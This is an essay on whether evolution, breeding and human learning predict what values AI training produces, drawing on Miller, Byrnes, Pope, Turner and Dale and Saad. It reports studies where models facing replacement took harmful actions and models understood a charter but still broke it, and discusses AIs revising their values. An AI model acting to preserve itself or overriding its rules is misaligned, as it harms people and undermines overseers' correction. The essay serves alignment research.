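Natural selection left animals with biases that can mislead them in new surroundings, and AI training can leave models with similar biases. Some writers go further and treat evolution as evidence about what training will produce. Their best-known argument concerns inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of an individual's genes reach later generations, including through relatives. Selection favoured human ancestors with high fitness, yet people happily use contraception. These writers argue that an AI trained towards one objective may likewise end up with a different goal.

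*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, so people can't have strayed from them. But it shows how to restate the argument without goals, by treating fitness like the error that training reduces. It is harder to determine whether evolution and AI training are similar enough for us to learn much about one from the other.

### Genes and the brains they build

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposes that AI researchers study how natural selection shaped brains to act in ways that help genes spread. Genes change slowly, while the brains they help build react at once to things no ancestor met. People might one day be in a position similar to that of genes, with AI systems far more capable than themselves. Selection could shape brains this way even though genes don't want anything, because animals whose brains led them to neglect food or mates left few descendants.

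A 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman shows how selection can shape what creatures learn. Their simulated creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators. Each creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that rated its situation. The first network learned during the creature's life, using the second network's ratings as rewards. Genes fixed the second network at birth. If it rated predators as good, the creature got better at running towards them until one ate it. Over many generations such ratings died out, and the creatures that remained quickly learned useful behaviour.

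Miller concludes that animals need many specific rewards, because a single reward for leaving descendants would come too late. An animal can't learn whom to mate with from how its grandchildren fare, and many invertebrates die before they see any offspring, so rewards have to depend on things an animal can perceive now. Miller therefore doubts that one formula will make an AI behave well everywhere, and expects a robot that looks after children to need a different solution from a system that shares electricity with people.

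Miller also thinks developers should be cautious because evolution needed an immense number of failures, and developers can't risk that many. This inference is weaker, because natural selection reaches every result by trial and error, even results an engineer would find easy. The number of failures is therefore little evidence of how hard the problem is.

### Learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a more detailed theory of how genes guide learning. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with random connections and learns everything from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that genes specify. An essay in the magazine Asterisk compares the learning subsystem to an untrained neural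 network and the steering subsystem to the source of its rewards. Beavers and squirrels may learn in similar ways, but a beaver might find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while a young squirrel attends to acorns.

The theory has to explain how fixed rules can respond to ideas that didn't exist when the rules evolved. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but no gene encodes the concept of an admired colleague. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors, called Thought Assessors, that each learn to predict one signal from the steering subsystem.

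On this account, for example, an innate circuit makes a baby laugh when the baby detects slight danger but is basically safe, as when a parent tickles it. A Thought Assessor strengthens its connections to brain activity that helps predict the laughter and weakens its other connections. Years later, the same Thought Assessor can respond to a joke about an awkward dinner party, although the innate circuit has no information about dinner parties.

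The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which would make sense if genes specify those regions in detail. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different parts of their learning centre. Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows that Thought Assessors exist, and the essay describes the details as far from proven.

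Under this theory, prepared fear could work through an innate circuit that reacts faintly to snakelike shapes, so that the learning subsystem needs only a little experience to connect them with danger. Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem, whereas Ohman and Mineka put it at the centre of an evolved fear module. Both views could be partly right if the amygdala learns from signals that fixed circuits elsewhere supply.

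Byrnes hopes the brain's rewards can inspire rewards for AI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI should be able to as well. But someone would have to work out which drives to include, and *We need a field of Reward Function Design* says only that the brain's rewards lead to compassion "at least, sometimes".

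The approach also depends on what future AI looks like. Byrnes expects it to resemble the brain, with continuous learning guided by built-in rewards. Asterisk concedes that if large language models prove sufficient, the theory has little to offer AI safety.

### Training compared with a human lifetime

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks developers should compare training with one person's life instead of with evolution. Selection acted on genes, which affect how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. A person's values then come from experience. Training directly changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour, much as experience changes the connections in a brain. Byrnes makes a related case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*.

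This is a strong point about a single training run, but developers also work at a second level. They try different data and rewards, keep what works and use it for the next model. Meta-learning combines both levels in one procedure. A series of models therefore resembles an evolving population more than any single model does.

Pope adds that we can learn from billions of people, each with slightly different experiences and rewards, whereas humans evolved only once. But people share most of their genes and have very similar brains, so they are not billions of independent cases. Researchers can also repeat evolution in other species. Dunlap and Stephens's experiment with flies is better evidence about how selection sets a learning bias than any number of human biographies, though it doesn't show how human values formed.

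Pope's best argument is that people don't value genetic fitness because none of our distant ancestors had the concept. Without it, none could have had an inherited tendency to care about fitness, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. A language model, by contrast, can define honesty and describe what its developers want, so people's indifference to fitness is weak evidence that an AI will be indifferent to an objective it understands.

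Understanding an objective doesn't guarantee caring about it, though. In the shipping task described earlier, models quoted the charter but still picked the cheaper crew. Pope doesn't claim that alignment is easy, and points out that people don't simply pursue their own brains' rewards. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them overwhelming pleasure but killed someone they loved.

Pope still finds human learning fairly reassuring, because people's values are usually closely related to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't use great power to get rid of them. But a developer needs to predict a model's values before training it, and it is much easier to tell which childhood experiences mattered in hindsight than in advance.

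Pope once gave human learning about 60% of the weight on this question, evolution 4%, and everything else, including experiments on AI models, 36%. Pope later shifted much of the weight to those experiments. This seems right, since an experiment that changes a model's training and measures its values doesn't depend on any analogy.

### What genes can specify

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that genes can't directly attach feelings to learned concepts. A person learns what death is, and the brain cells that come to represent it probably aren't in a predictable place, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes the person afraid. They can specify a circuit that responds to signals from the eyes, because those signals arrive at predictable places. Genes could produce an inborn liking for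 babies' faces this way, but an inborn dislike of cheating would need a less direct explanation.

Turner considers whether learned concepts might reliably end up in the same place relative to one another. But in people blind from birth, the brain's functional areas develop quite differently. A circuit that relied on the concept of a person being in the usual place would probably fail in these people, yet they care about others.

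A commenter on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that a learned detector can take over from a rough innate one, as in imprinting. Birds that imprint on people are making the mistake one would expect from a rough detector.

Another reply is that animals regulated hunger and other bodily states long before they had a cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting those states, its concepts become tied to them, and genes don't need to specify where in the cortex those concepts form. For example, the sight of a threatening stranger with a knife sets the heart racing, and the brain learns to avoid situations that lead to that feeling.

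Turner accepts that genes can work through the senses and the body. The disagreement is mainly about how much genes can do through these indirect methods. Turner's estimate of the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought has ranged from 3% to 30%. It reached the top of that range in 2024, after researchers developed gradient routing, a technique that confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. Genes might do something comparable in the brain, but nobody has shown this.

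In *The heritability of human values*, Miller criticised Turner and Pope's broader theory of values. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, but not how the genes have their effect. Genes that made someone a little more sensitive to pain or more fond of company could change that person's later values without specifying any of them. A commenter on Miller's article estimated that describing the brain's innate rewards would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

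### What prepared fear adds

Prepared fear, such as the laboratory monkeys' readiness to fear snakes, fits Turner's claim quite well. A snake has a visible shape, so genes could specify a response to that shape without locating any learned concept.

A commenter on Turner's essay suggests that the readiness might lie entirely in attention. If snakelike shapes attract an animal's attention, it will notice them more often when something frightening happens, and ordinary learning will then produce the fear. But then snakes should also have been a better signal for food than flowers, and Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned about both at a similar rate. Garcia's results are even harder to explain by attention alone, because his rats linked taste with illness but not with shock. Genes seem able to favour particular pairings of cue and outcome as well as particular cues.

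These pairings still involve signals that reach the brain by fixed routes, such as taste from the tongue and nausea from the gut, whereas dishonesty has no characteristic shape or flavour. Prepared fear therefore shows that simple inherited machinery can produce quite specific learning, but not that genes can make an abstract moral principle easy to learn.

An AI developer has an advantage over evolution because pretraining text already contains words such as "honesty", along with many examples and explanations. The developer can therefore refer to the concept without knowing which weights will represent it. After training, researchers can also look inside the model for the pattern of activity that matches the concept, as Nadaf did for recklessness.

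### Selective breeding

Selective breeding may resemble AI training more closely than natural selection does. A breeder chooses the animals' surroundings and which traits to select for, much as a developer chooses training text and rewards. Human learning is less similar in this respect because nobody chose the rewards in a human brain, some of which encourage cruelty or a wish to dominate.

Dogs are an encouraging example, because people bred wolves into mostly good companions. But no dog has had power over its owner's future, so dogs' good behaviour is weak evidence of how a far more capable animal would behave. A superintelligent dog might prefer to replace people with owners who better satisfied its desires, for example by walking it more often.

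Breeding can also select for a simpler trait than the breeder had in mind. One of Bond's rat strains was bred to be good at avoiding shocks, but the breeding partly selected for a tendency to run whether or not running helped.

The table compares the main features of each process.

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Human learning | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Genes | Connections in the brain | Weights |
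| What guides the changes | Survival and reproduction | The breeder's choices | Experience and inborn rewards | Text, then examples and rewards the developer chooses |
| How it finds improvements | Tries existing variation | Tries existing variation | Adjusts an individual brain | Calculates a change for each weight |
| Can researchers rerun it from the same start? | Roughly, in species such as flies | Roughly | No | Yes, almost exactly |

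### Differences that matter to a developer

The last row matters most in practice. Developers can test a claim about early training directly by copying a model and giving each copy a different training history, as Lu and colleagues did. Biologists often have to infer the effects of evolutionary history from how species differ. The main obstacle for developers is expense, which often limits them to one model for each kind of training.

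A model's biases also come largely from human writing, which, unlike genes, can state a value and give the reasons for it. In the midtraining experiments, adding reasons seemed to make models less likely to distort the meaning of their rules.

A model trained on human writing may also pick up faults that natural selection produced in people. In Li and colleagues' tests, models that faced replacement often took harmful actions before the extra training, though nobody had bred them to survive. *The Selfish Machine* describes an optimistic argument that AI needn't share the selfishness of living things, because it isn't a product of the same ruthless competition, but these results count against it.

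Animals also learn from what happens to their bodies, whereas a model can read about poison without becoming ill. In reinforcement learning, a model usually receives a single score for each answer, even if the developer calculated it from several standards. Garcia's result depended on illness and shock being different kinds of outcome. A single score has no equivalent of that difference, so the reward alone can't produce a selective association like the rat's. A developer could send several separate signals, as the fly's dopamine neurons do, but it is unclear whether this would lead to better values.

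Most of the animal evidence concerns avoidance, fear and attachment. A rat that refuses sweet water isn't following a principle. The evidence closest to moral values concerns social drives. Asterisk mentions circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead a mouse to seek company. A liking for company might help an animal become kind, but it is very different from fairness towards strangers. Animal research is therefore a better guide to how experience interacts with a bias than to which values a model will acquire.

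### Whether human biases deserve copying

Even if developers could copy the biases that evolution gave people, they might not want to. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the origins of our values to cast doubt on them. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to these arguments, natural selection is like the pill, because it shaped our values and favours whatever helps genes to spread, whether or not that is right.

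Bayes' rule makes the reasoning clearer:

odds that a belief is true, given that you hold it = prior odds × P(you hold it | true) / P(you hold it | false)

The pill would produce the belief whether or not it was true, so the final ratio is 1 and holding the belief is no evidence for it. If a reliable atlas had produced the belief, the ratio would be well above 1. The dispute over moral values is about whether they are more like the belief from the pill or the belief from the atlas. For instance, if a taste for revenge spread because it deterred attackers, it would have spread even if revenge were wrong.

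Some versions of the argument target particular values, such as retribution or favouring our own species, while others target all of morality. The broad versions are harder to accept. Critics say the same reasoning would also undermine other beliefs we have good reason to keep. Another reply is that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, so evolution can't have led us away from an independent truth. But Dale and Saad point out that people might give up some attitudes after reflecting carefully on where they came from, so this reply doesn't protect every value.

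Developers can't avoid the issue by training an AI to follow people's preferences, because people may prefer to revise a value once they learn where it came from. A vote doesn't avoid it either, because somebody must first decide whose preferences count, and the voters might exclude animals or conscious machines out of an inherited bias towards their own group.

An advanced AI might also meet these arguments on its own and change its values in response. It could apply them to its own training, since its developers may have chosen its values for reasons that have little to do with moral truth. Dale and Saad think it safer for an AI to change too little than too much. A wrong response to a philosophical argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't fix an AI that was already dangerous. People can later correct an AI that changes too little, provided it still accepts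 correction.

They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In a simple test, developers might give three copies of GPT-4 different moral theories and show them invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the vote had to be unanimous, one vote against would prevent the killing.

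Dale and Saad acknowledge that the idea has a weakness where doing nothing is dangerous, as in motorway driving. Copies of one model might also fail together, because fine-tuning them on different theories would leave much of their shared pretraining intact. Christian and colleagues' reward models kept traces of their base models through tens of thousands of preference comparisons, so a parliament would probably need members with different pretraining.

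A rival proposal treats the evolutionary origin of values as a reason to study them more closely. An AI learning human values would use evolutionary psychology to define them as the preferences that nearly all people share because of their common ancestry. Researchers could study these preferences scientifically, and the approach would help explain why some of them, such as a love of sugar, harm us.

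Debunking arguments don't refute the proposal, because it doesn't address whether evolved human preferences are morally right. They do reveal that gap, which matters because shared human tendencies include hostility to outsiders as well as compassion, and an AI that copied our instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous. Where an evolved preference no longer suits modern life, supporters would ask what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, so the hardest decisions would depend on that reflection rather than on evolutionary psychology. Evolutionary psychology is also immature, and many of its hypotheses are easier to propose than to test. It might still help with basic points on which almost everyone agrees, such as that an AI shouldn't kill people.

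### What the evolutionary argument can still support

The contraception example shows that a process can favour one result and produce a learner that cares about another, but not how likely this is in AI training, because people never had the chance to value fitness. CoinRun shows the same thing with fewer complications, since its designers chose the reward and could move the coin.

A more useful inference is that an earlier process can make a later lesson easy to learn without teaching it. Evolution and training don't have to work in the same way for this to hold, since researchers have produced the effect in both flies and neural networks. Only experiments on models can show whether it works for a particular value in a particular model.
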